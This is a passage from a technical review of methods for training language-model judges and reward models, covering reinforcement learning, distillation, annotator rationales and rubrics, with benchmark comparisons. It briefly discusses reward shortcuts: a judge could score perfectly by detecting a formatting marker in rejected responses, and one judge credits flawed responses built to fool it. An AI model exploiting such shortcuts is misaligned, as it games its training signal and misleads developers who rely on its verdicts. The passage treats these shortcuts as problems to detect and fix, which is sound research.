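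| RM-R1, 32B | 64,000 | RewardBench | 85.8% | 89.0% (distillation) | 91.4% |
| Think-J, 8B | 9,800 | RewardBench | 68.8% | 76.5% (distillation) | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 237,000 | RewardBench | not reported | 84.5% (rejection sampling) | 86.0% |
| JudgePanel, 14B | 8,500 | RewardBench | 86.2% | 89.5% (distillation) | 91.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved on the alternative in every row, by 1.5 to 7.6 points. But in most rows, other training accounts for a large part of the total gain.

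J1 offers the cleanest comparison between reinforcement learning and DPO because it used the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge trained with two rounds of DPO. About 17,000 pairs came from real user requests, with an answer to an altered version of the request as the worse response, and 5,000 came from mathematics problems with known answers. Reinforcement learning had a larger advantage on harder material. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy was 30.2% for the smaller EvalPlanner and 42.0% for the smaller J1. At 70 billion parameters, the JudgeBench scores were closer, at 56.6% and 60.0%, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench (93.8% to 93.3%). EvalPlanner was prompted to plan its evaluation first, but this probably doesn't explain the results, since J1 did about equally well with a similar prompt.

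Think-J's experiments support the same conclusion. With the same starting data, GRPO beat a method based on DPO on RewardBench by 0.9 points for a Llama model and 2.0 points for a Qwen model. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the reward, scored much lower on Llama, at 73.2%. The PPO results for Qwen are identical in every category to those of an SFT judge in the same paper, which looks like a copying error and weakens the case against PPO.

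Before reinforcement learning, Huang, He and colleagues used distillation, fine-tuning their judges on 707 judgments by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They chose varied, difficult examples on which existing judges failed at least once in three tries. For the Llama judge, distillation alone added 7.7 points on RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone added 12.0, and the two together added 15.3. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the judge learns partly the same things from both methods.

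For RM-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for 8,700 examples. It got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those judgments after seeing the right answer. Chen, Li and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning alone was not enough, but on RewardBench it supplied most of the improvement:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 85.8% |
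| Reinforcement learning | 89.5% |
| The same, with a prompt to write criteria or solve the problem first | 90.8% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning with that prompt | 91.4% |

In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward also rose smoothly with distillation but dropped sharply near the end of training without it.

Reinforcement learning also worked better than SFT on the verdicts alone. The researchers trained one copy of the distilled model with each method. Both did well on RewardBench (91.4% with reinforcement learning and 91.2% with SFT). On RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world request, reinforcement learning raised the distilled model's score from 72.0% to 73.0%, while SFT lowered it to 65.4%.

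Chen, Li and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning from R1. This judge scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for the judge trained from the ordinary Qwen model. The 4.8-point difference is larger than the 2.8 points that reinforcement learning had added to the ordinary model after distillation. On RMB, though, the judge built on the reasoning model scored lower, at 69.8% against 73.0%.

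JudgeLRM shows that a judge can score well on familiar data without beating its starting model on other benchmarks. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained it on JudgeLM's data, and it beat an SFT judge built from the same model by 4.7 points on PandaLM. The SFT judge gave its scores before any explanation, so the comparison also reflects the benefit of reasoning first. When Qian and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 55.8% on JudgeBench and 76.3% on RewardBench, below the 57.7% and 78.8% that its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored with only a prompt.

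**Comparison with sampling more judgments.** According to the scores listed by Chen, Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by 1.5 points on RewardBench and 2.0 points on RMB. Sampling 32 judgments and combining them with the help of another reward model raised the RewardBench score by a further 4.4 points, to 90.4%. J1 gained less from sampling, as a majority vote over 32 judgments raised the larger judge's overall PPE score from 69.6% to 70.4%.

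### JudgePanel and several rewards at once

Qian and colleagues had a panel of large models discuss 20,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts would take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both responses say 16 hours. One panel member preferred the clearer response, and two called it a tie, one because both were wrong and the other because both were right. After a discussion, a final judge chose a tie, reasoning that shirts dry at the same time, so both responses should have said four hours.

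The researchers kept the roughly 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label and trained Qwen3-14B to write similar ones by itself. This stage raised its RM-Bench score from 72.3% to 83.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on a single model's reasoning, without a discussion, raised the score to only 77.6%.

The reinforcement learning stage used four rewards. One was for the correct verdict, with partial credit if the imaginary panel had the right answer earlier but lost it. The others were for useful discussion, for skipping discussion when the panel already agreed on the right answer, and for correct formatting. Training with ordinary GRPO on a fixed-weight sum of these rewards lowered the RewardBench score from 89.5% to 87.5% and left the RM-Bench score almost unchanged.

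The researchers fixed this by normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them, and by adjusting the weights every five steps, raising the weight of any reward whose average was below its target. The judge learned the format within about 50 steps. After that, the format reward hardly varied within a group, and the judge had more to learn from the other rewards.

JudgePanel scored 74.5% on a 620-pair version of JudgeBench, with a consistent accuracy of 68.0%. The best prompted frontier models still score well above that on JudgeBench. The paper's RM-Bench figures need checking, because consistent accuracy (89.5%) is higher than ordinary accuracy (87.5%), which is impossible if both cover the same pairs.

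### A verdict reward without online sampling

*CompassJudger-2* applies the same idea to a fixed set of judgments by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After rejection sampling, SFT covers the reasoning, and the separate loss on the verdict token is:

L = max(0, 10 − ln p(correct verdict) + ln p(wrong verdict))

The loss reaches zero only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the wrong one. This method saves the compute needed to sample new judgments during training, but the judge never learns from its own reasoning mistakes.

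The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 69.9% without the verdict loss. Most of that gain came from RMB, where the score rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. The prompted starting model averaged 57.3%, so the training data seems to matter far more than the loss. But part of the gap between the starting model and the trained judges is misleading, because the starting model scored 23.2% on JudgeBench in this comparison and 57.7% in the test by Qian and colleagues, who left out verdicts that their program couldn't read.

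### What the reward leaves unsupervised

A verdict reward, like the filter in rejection sampling, doesn't depend on the judge's argument, so the judge can choose its own criteria. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learned to set out criteria, write a reference answer and check the responses again, but its prompt already included instructions to give criteria, a comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer.

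Chen, Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response is a bare list of 11 symptoms, and the other explains seven. A judge trained with reinforcement learning alone preferred the list because it was organised and comprehensive. RM-R1, which was also trained with distillation, gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other response, matching the gold verdict. Its reasoning criticised the list for including vision loss as a symptom, calling it untypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so even the judgment with better criteria contained a doubtful argument. It would still have received the full reward because its verdict was correct.

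A discussion from JudgePanel's training protocol shows the same problem in a coding task. Two programs are meant to find the smallest number of operations that reduces one number to zero. Program B is correct. Program A lacks a necessary check, so for the inputs 5 and 2 it returns 2 when the task is impossible. One panel member preferred A, then switched to B after another argued that Python's binary form of a negative number contains no 1s. That is false (the binary form of −5 contains two) and irrelevant, because A already rejects negative numbers. The panel reached the right verdict partly through this bad argument, yet JudgePanel's reward for useful discussion gives full marks to any change of mind followed by a correct verdict.

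Faults in the data can make the judge's criteria even worse. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in about 30% of Skywork's preference dataset, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that never appeared in the preferred ones. A judge could earn a perfect reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, regardless of its written reasoning about quality. The researchers removed that part of the data before training. A developer can search for such shortcuts by training a very simple classifier on features such as length, formatting and individual tokens. If the classifier predicts the labels well, the judge can learn to use the same features. Annotators' written reasons can also help, since they show which criteria people used.

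## Learning from annotators' written reasons

A label such as "B is better" doesn't show a judge model which criterion decided the comparison. If a user asks for a project description of one or two sentences, the annotator may choose B because response A fills a page, but the judge has to infer that reason from the label.

Some datasets include annotators' reasons for their preferences. HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, contains short justifications, typically 10 to 50 words long. Most of the methods covered so far ignore them.

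### One model as student and teacher

In September 2026, Hong and colleagues used the rationales to train judges through self-distillation, in which one model plays two roles. The student reads the question and the two responses. The teacher is the same model with the annotator's rationale added to its prompt. Each training example involves three steps:

1. The student writes a judgment.
2. At every token of that judgment, both the student and the teacher predict the next token from the text so far.
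3. Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's.

The teacher doesn't write its own judgment, and the finished judge works without rationales. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives three reasons for the method's popularity: the student gets feedback at every token, the developer doesn't need a second model, and the student learns from text it writes itself.

The loss is:

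L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ, z) )

- T is the number of tokens in the judgment.
- sₜ is everything the student has read and written before token t.
- z is the rationale, which only the teacher reads.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's.

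Suppose the judge's next word must be a criterion, either "correctness" or "clarity". The student assigns each a probability of 50%, while the teacher assigns 97% to "correctness" and 3% to "clarity". The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.97) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.03) = 1.08. It would be 0 if the two assigned the same probabilities.

GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, while self-distillation concentrates the training signal on the choice of criteria. In 102 judgments that Hong and colleagues analysed, the words that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the self-distillation loss.

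### The entropy shift and the mask

The rationale can make the teacher more certain than the student or less certain. Hong and colleagues measure this with the entropy shift:

ΔHₜ = H(student) − H(teacher)

H is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In the example above, the student's entropy is 0.693 and the teacher's is 0.135, so the shift is +0.56.

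In one of the paper's examples of a positive shift, the request was to explain some TypeScript code. The student spread its probability over several criteria. The rationale contained the phrase "correctly includes", and the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness".

A story-writing task shows the opposite. The student gave "Originality" 83%, but the rationale emphasised "factually verifiable" details. The teacher spread its probability over alternatives including "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity". With only two options, a student split of 83/17 and a teacher split of 50/50 would give a shift of 0.456 − 0.693 = −0.24.

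Hong and colleagues argue that a large positive shift makes the judge more likely to memorise one word for a criterion, whereas a negative shift keeps several suitable words available. They therefore mask the 70% of positions with the highest shift in each judgment, so 60 tokens of a 200-token judgment count towards the loss.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Judges trained with the mask used a wider range of criteria than those trained without it. Reversing the mask, so that it kept the highest shifts, lowered the 30-billion-parameter judge's average benchmark score to 79.2%, from 80.2% without a mask. But it raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 77.7% to 78.4%. If high shifts mainly caused memorisation, training on them alone should have made the smaller judge worse.

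### Results on unfamiliar benchmarks

Hong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on their cleaned version of HelpSteer3-Preference. For comparison, they trained the same models on only the verdicts, using Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant without the two divisions. They tested the judges on RM-Bench and on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain. Both tests are out-of-distribution, meaning their material differs in kind from the training data.

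The table shows accuracy for the 30-billion-parameter judges:

| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation | Self-distillation with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat | 74.07% | 76.74% | 80.53% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 71.79% | 78.53% | 79.16% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 80.00% | 86.26% | 85.66% |
| RM-Bench Math | 95.59% | 94.45% | 95.63% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 87.43% | 81.42% | 84.15% |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | 92.44% | 87.33% | 88.44% |
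| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.31% | 80.17% | 82.50% |

Plain self-distillation was no better than Dr. GRPO overall, but each was better in different categories. The mask then added 2.3 points. The 4-billion-parameter judges averaged 76.14% with Dr. GRPO, 77.70% with plain self-distillation and 79.04% with the mask.

Hong and colleagues describe the first three categories in the table as subjective and mathematics as objective. They conclude that rationales help most when the judge has to decide which criteria matter. The loss in mathematics is small, since 87.43% and 84.15% differ by six of 183 questions. Safety doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because the masked judge scored 4 points below Dr. GRPO at the larger size and 5 points above it at the smaller one.

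These tests are also less subjective than the label "subjective" implies. The wrong responses in RM-Bench Chat contain deliberate factual errors, and those in Focus answer an altered prompt. The gains suggest that the judge learned to give such faults more weight than polish, which is useful, but they are little evidence about its taste.

The size of the mask's benefit is also uncertain. Masking 30%, 50% and 70% of positions gave average scores of 80.63%, 80.68% and 82.50%, so most of the gain appeared at 70%. These scores come from the test benchmarks themselves, so the 82.50% may be too high.

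A test on creative writing comes closer to measuring taste. GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each winner with a reference response. The winners beat the reference 55.6% of the time when the Dr. GRPO judge chose them, 61.2% with plain self-distillation and 63.2% with the mask. The rationales seem to help with creative writing as well, though the mask adds little. However, the final verdicts came from another language model, and the researchers didn't use the judges to train a policy model.

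### What the teacher knows

HelpSteer3-Preference's guidelines told annotators to begin each justification with which response was better and by how much. Hong and colleagues' cleaning steps don't remove these sentences, so the teacher is usually given the verdict along with the reason. A teacher given only the verdict might have produced some of the same gains, but none of the experiments tests this.

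Hong and colleagues compared the rationales with longer feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rubric for each training example, on average 7.7 times as long as the rationale. With the mask, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.65% when it learned from rubrics and 79.04% when it learned from rationales. The researchers suggest that the rubrics included criteria that had little to do with the annotators' preferences.

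The method has two limits, according to the paper. It needs rationales that identify a decisive criterion, so the judge may learn very little from a comment such as "Response 1 is more helpful". Self-distillation can also cause hallucination and unstable training in models that write long reasoning, and the researchers didn't train any models of that kind.

Other work supports the second concern. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a case where giving the teacher the same extra information helped instruction-tuned models and harmed reasoning models. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the method can suppress checking and self-correction. This is likely because the teacher is given the answer and has no need to check its work. The student learns to imitate the teacher's confidence but still has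 to find the answer itself.

### Rewarding reasons that match people's

Rationales can also supply part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues, who compared the reasons given by o3 and o3-mini, used this approach to train judges called RationaleRM. They had GPT-5 split each HelpSteer3 rationale into separate reasons. During training, the judge listed its own reasons before its verdict, and another language model matched them one to one with the annotator's. The reward was:

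reward = average precision × verdict reward

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, so the judge gets nothing for good reasons if its verdict is wrong. Average precision rewards the judge for finding the annotator's reasons and for listing them early. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge's first and second reasons had matched instead, it would be (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50.

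Compared with a verdict reward alone, this raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's score from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3.1 and 9.1 points on the same benchmarks. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

The reward changed the reasons even more. Before training, the model recovered 25% of the annotators' reasons. Training on verdicts alone reduced this to 21%, and the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. This is direct evidence that training a judge on verdicts alone can improve its verdicts while making its explanations worse.

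But much of the improvement may be specific to HelpSteer3's annotators. On creative writing, where other people wrote the reasons, the combined reward raised the share recovered only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

### When most examples have no rationale

RationaleRM needs a written reason for every training example, but most preference datasets contain only labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to work around this by rewarding good reasons on examples with human critiques and only the verdict on the rest. The judge did worse than when they rewarded only the verdict on every example.

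Their method, RM-NLHF, trains a second model to predict how well a judgment's reasons would match a person's. This second model provides the reward for examples without critiques, and the researchers keep updating it as the judge changes. They report that rewarding reasons raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. However, the paper's seven scores for the judge trained this way average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. Each training step took 26% longer.

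Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, compared several methods on the same starting models. They used 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only labels. Their own method trains a helper model on the critiques to list the points that a good judgment of each example should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and a judgment with the right verdict earns extra reward for:

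F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If every sampled judgment in a group reaches the wrong verdict, ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal, so the judge tries again with the list of points but without the answer.

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

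| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with a verdict reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RationaleRM's method (12,000 examples) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Training a judge to imitate annotators' critiques was the least effective way to use them, and it made the smaller model worse. RationaleRM's method performed about as well as GRPO with a fifth as many examples. Written reasons may make each example more useful, but there is no GRPO run on the same 12,000 examples to test this.

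EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than GRPO at both judge sizes. When the researchers limited the extra supervision to the 12,000 examples with critiques, the larger judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with GRPO, so most of the benefit came from extending that supervision to the other 48,000 examples. Some of the gain may come from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model that prepared the helpers' training data.

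### Do rationales state the real reasons?

All of these methods assume that an annotator's rationale is a good guide to why one response is better, but people's explanations of their own choices aren't always reliable. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the choice before asking for a justification. Some participants didn't notice and defended the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap either, but their justifications still fitted their original choice, so even an annotator who misses the swap may give a real reason.

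*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested whether people's rationales contained enough information for a model to predict their labels. Across six datasets, the rationales sometimes contained too little.

Instructions also influence what annotators write. HelpSteer3-Preference's guidelines ranked the criteria, with overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and stated that length should rarely affect the preference directly. Yet 31.2% of the justifications contain words about length or detail. Some of these words, such as "comprehensive", may refer to completeness. But an annotator who simply prefers longer responses could use the same word, and a judge trained on that rationale would learn to justify a bias toward length as a preference for completeness.

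A rationale can be useful even if it didn't determine the annotator's choice. If it correctly points out that a response breaks the length limit, the judge can learn to check length limits. Sun and colleagues therefore argue for assessing whether reasons support the verdict, not whether they match a person's, because an argument that resembles the annotator's can still rest on false claims. Their DeCert method needs no human rationales, but it relies on language models to recognise good reasoning. This proved difficult in a small RM-NLHF test of 49 critiques, where GPT-5-mini assessed 49% correctly on its own and 86% when it could compare the critiques' main arguments with a person's. DeCert divides the task into smaller checks, which may work better, but the result suggests that human reasons are still useful for testing a judge's explanations even when a developer doesn't train on them.

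## Training judges to apply rubrics

A rubric, written for one task or prompt, gives the judge its criteria before a comparison, whereas an annotator's rationale shows afterwards which criterion decided it.

### From criteria to a score

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, mention a request for a walking tour for elderly people. The user doesn't ask for rest breaks or accessible routes, but a good response needs both. A developer might write this rubric:

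| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The route avoids stairs and steep streets | 5 | Yes |
| There is a rest stop at least every half hour | 3 | No |
| The tour takes no more than two hours | 2 | Yes |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum, Σ wₖsₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is the response's score on it. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from rubrics of different lengths comparable.

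In a weighted sum, minor successes can make up for a serious failure. A tour that includes three flights of stairs but meets the other two criteria still scores 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks some criteria as essential, and failing any one of them sets the whole score to 0.

The wording of a criterion determines how much work it leaves to the judge. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare two criteria for an explanation of why water expands when it freezes. One requires the response to attribute the expansion to hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check by reading. The other requires a "scientifically accurate explanation", which a judge can't check without knowledge of the science. They also point out that a vague request, such as "explain machine learning", tends to produce vague criteria, because there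 are too many good answers to list what each should contain. The prompts in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) require the rubric writer to limit each criterion to a single pass/fail test tied to the user's request.

A judge can mark all the criteria at once or one at a time. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion, so that a response's success on one doesn't affect the verdict on the next. Marking eight responses against five criteria this way takes 40 calls instead of eight.

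Developers train judges both to apply rubrics and to write them. These are different skills, and a judge that applies rubrics well may write them badly.

### Prometheus

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained an early open judge to apply custom rubrics. Each rubric had one criterion, such as whether a response is formal enough to send to one's boss, and described what each score from 1 to 5 meant. GPT-4 produced most of the training data:

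1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics themselves.
2. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and paraphrased the new ones, so that the judge wouldn't depend on particular words.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, 20,000 in total.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer and five responses, one meant to deserve each score, with feedback explaining the score.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the 100,000 responses to write the feedback before the score. The gold label was the score GPT-4 wrote the response to match, which isn't necessarily the score the response deserved.

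They also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge with one component missing. The table shows how well each version's scores correlated with the gold scores on new instructions, and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, a separate set of 80 prompts:

| Version | Rubrics from training | Unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
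| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the rubric hardly mattered when Prometheus had trained on it, probably because GPT-4 had written the instructions to fit the rubrics and the judge could guess the standard from the instruction. Removing it mattered more in the other two tests. On data like the training set, the reference answer mattered most. Much of what Prometheus learned was therefore how to compare a response with a reference answer.

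### A reward for every criterion

Prometheus learned to give one score for one criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues, at Huawei, trained a judge to mark a whole list. The tasks were questions about images, and each had its own rubric, with about three criteria on average. The training has four steps:

1. Several frontier models propose criteria for a question, and a further step merges them into one rubric.
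2. The same kind of panel marks sampled responses. Each model gives every criterion no credit, half credit or full credit (0, 0.5 or 1), and the median becomes the gold label. If three models give 0, 1 and 1, the label is 1.
3. The judge marks the same responses. Where a program can check a criterion, such as the time shown on a clock, the judge only copies the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the right answer.
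4. Reinforcement learning gives the judge one reward for valid formatting and another for the share of criteria it gets right. If it marks two of three criteria correctly, the second reward is 0.67. Its written reasoning earns nothing.

The training set had 18,251 items and 58,224 criteria, 61% of them checkable by a program. On 1,000 test items, the judge's accuracy on individual criteria was 71.7% before training, 94.3% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same kind of data and 95.0% after reinforcement learning. SFT produced nearly all of the gain. Much of that gain came from learning the procedure, since the untrained model chose the right way to check a criterion only 82.0% of the time. On the criteria that needed judgment, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 91.4% with SFT and to 93.1% with reinforcement learning.

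The panel of frontier models also supplied the test labels, so the judge gets credit for sharing the panel's mistakes.

In a separate test, the judge gave undeserved credit to 18.0% of 1,000 flawed responses designed to fool it. The rate rose to 22.4% when the judge could see the right answers that the program would use, apparently because it sometimes copied the right answer instead of looking for it in the response. Its accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed (95.0% and 94.6%), so a normal test set would not have revealed the problem.

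### FairJudge

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat a verdict as depending on three things: the responses, the context (including the rubric), and whether the judge is comparing responses or scoring one. They rebuilt JudgeLM-style records into 16,000 training examples, each with an explicit rubric. The rubric is always part of the input, and some examples also train the judge to write it.

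Training began with SFT, which taught the judge to follow the rubric. DPO then paired judgments that followed the rubric with judgments swayed by order, length or formatting. Finally, GRPO rewarded the judge when its scores for two responses agreed with its direct comparison of them.

The 8-billion-parameter judge matched human judgments on 76.8% of PandaLM's test set, compared with 69.6% for its starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its scores were consistent with its comparisons on only 65.5% of examples, up from 60.6%. On the researchers' own benchmark, agreement rose from 66.4% to 71.5%, but that benchmark came from the same pipeline as the training data.

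Leaving out any one of the three stages lowered agreement on all three main test sets. The researchers didn't train a version without rubrics, so these results don't show how much the rubrics contributed. In their main experiments, they also didn't change the rubric while keeping the responses the same, which would have been the most direct test of whether the judge adapts to different criteria.

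### Learning to write a rubric

Asking a language model for a rubric is simple, but the result often contains generic criteria that both responses being compared meet. Two systems look for more useful criteria by examining why people preferred one response to another.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The model writes a rubric made up of hard rules, which come from explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which describe less tangible qualities of the better response. In one example, the user wants a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric has three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, such as original expression. Two other trained judges chose a response that broke the limit. The rubric-based judge checked the hard rules first and chose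 correctly.

The same language model then judges the pair with the new rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the response that people preferred. This filter has the same weakness as rejection sampling, because a rubric can lead to the right verdict through a bad criterion. If people preferred the longer response, the criterion "gives thorough detail" will pass even if the detail wasn't useful.

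The researchers fine-tuned two models on the surviving rubrics:

- The generator learns to write the rubric from the prompt alone. It never sees the responses, so a developer can write a rubric once and reuse it for every response to that prompt.
- The judge reads the prompt, both responses and the rubric, and learns to write the verdict.

The pair of models, both built from Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.1% on ten sets of comparisons, compared with 57.7% for Qwen3-8B when prompted to write a rubric and then apply it. The largest gains were on RewardBench 2, where the score for Focus rose from 44.0% to 82.2% and for precise instruction following from 8.1% to 34.4%. Because both the generator and the judge had extra training, the 12.4-point gain doesn't show how much the rubrics themselves added. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge gives a better indication, averaging 64.9% without a rubric and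 71.3% with one written by GPT-4.1 mini. But its score on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, argue that rubrics like these contain too many criteria. When they removed a few criteria from the training data, the resulting judge's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. They take this as a sign that the criteria are redundant, though it would also happen if the rubric had little effect on the judge's verdicts.

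Their method adds a step before the rubric. A large model, Qwen3-235B, first analyses each of the two responses on the dimensions relevant to the task and must quote the passages that support its analysis. It then turns the differences between the two analyses into a short rubric, which must pass the same kind of filter. They trained the generator on 3,000 examples and the judge on another 3,000.

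| Judge (Qwen3-8B) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| Rubric from a generator trained without the analysis step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Rubric from the full method | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| The same, with a trained judge | 92.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% |

Most of the improvement came from better rubrics, and training the judge added only 1.2 points on average. The generator also needed very little data, since the average was 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000. The gain on RM-Bench may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the FARE paper reports 79.9% for the same model with only a prompt.

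Unlike the other generator, CDRRM's reads both responses before it writes the rubric. In the paper's example, the user wants an executive summary of a company's website, and one response stops mid-sentence. The first rule in the rubric is that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence. Few people would think of that rule without seeing the response, so the generator has already done much of the judging. This is fine if the aim is an accurate verdict, but the developer can't write such a rubric in advance or assume that it will suit other responses.

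A trained rubric generator can help judges other than the one it was trained with. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a generator using a Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters, then gave the generator's rubrics to larger judges. Qwen3-8B scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2 with these rubrics, up from 39.7% with rubrics from a prompted model. OLMo-3-7B, which belongs to a different model family, gained only 3.4 points.

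### New wording and new standards

A rubric-trained judge is attractive mainly because a developer can change the criteria without retraining it. Whether this works depends on how the new criteria differ from those used in training. If a judge was trained on "formal enough to send to my boss", then "suitable for an email to a manager" is just new wording, but "playful and humorous" is a new standard that could reverse the verdict on the same two emails.

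A judge that ignores the rubric and rewards general quality will pass a test that only rewords the criterion, because its verdict will stay the same. Testing whether a judge can apply a new standard requires keeping the responses fixed, swapping in a rubric that favours the other response, and checking whether the verdict changes. None of the results above comes from such a test.

Prometheus is usually cited as evidence that judges can apply rubrics they weren't trained on. The 13-billion-parameter judge's scores correlated with the gold scores at 0.861 on rubrics from its training set and 0.860 on 50 new ones. The paper says in one place that the new rubrics were written by hand and in another that they were generated like the training rubrics. Either way, GPT-4 produced the test responses and their scores by the same procedure as in training.

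On three other benchmarks (Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK), the correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47. When GPT-4 scored the responses again, its new scores correlated with its earlier ones at 0.84 to 0.95, so noise in the labels doesn't explain the drop. The new rubrics may not be the cause either, because these benchmarks also had shorter instructions and used responses from real chatbots.

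Kim and colleagues also trained a judge on only the 12 broad rubrics in FLASK. Its correlation on FLASK was 0.517, against 0.467 for Prometheus. On the 50 new rubrics its correlation was 0.454, about the same as the untrained model's 0.450. Training on a few rubrics evidently didn't teach it to apply others, which supports training on a wide variety. But a developer with one fixed rubric may do better by training a judge directly on it.

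The Huawei judge's 95.0% is also evidence of transfer, because every test question had its own rubric. However, the test questions came from the same three datasets as the training questions, and the same process produced the criteria for both.

Accuracy can also vary widely between criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had several models score writing on six aspects. DeepSeek's score matched the label exactly 35.8% of the time for cohesion but only 3.5% of the time for grammar. The figures were 39.9% and 19.0% for Gemini, and 45.3% and 50.4% for human raters. An average over many criteria would hide such failures, so a developer who adds a criterion needs labelled examples for that criterion.

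These results suggest that rubric-trained judges can apply new criteria similar to those they were trained on. They don't show that a judge will follow a standard that conflicts with how it usually judges responses.

### When the rubric omits the deciding criterion

Applying a rubric correctly can still lead to the wrong verdict. In the walking-tour example, the first response scored 0.7 and the one with stairs scored 0.5. If the developer forgets the criterion about stairs, the total weight falls to 5. The first response then scores 2/5 = 0.4, and the one with stairs scores 1.0.

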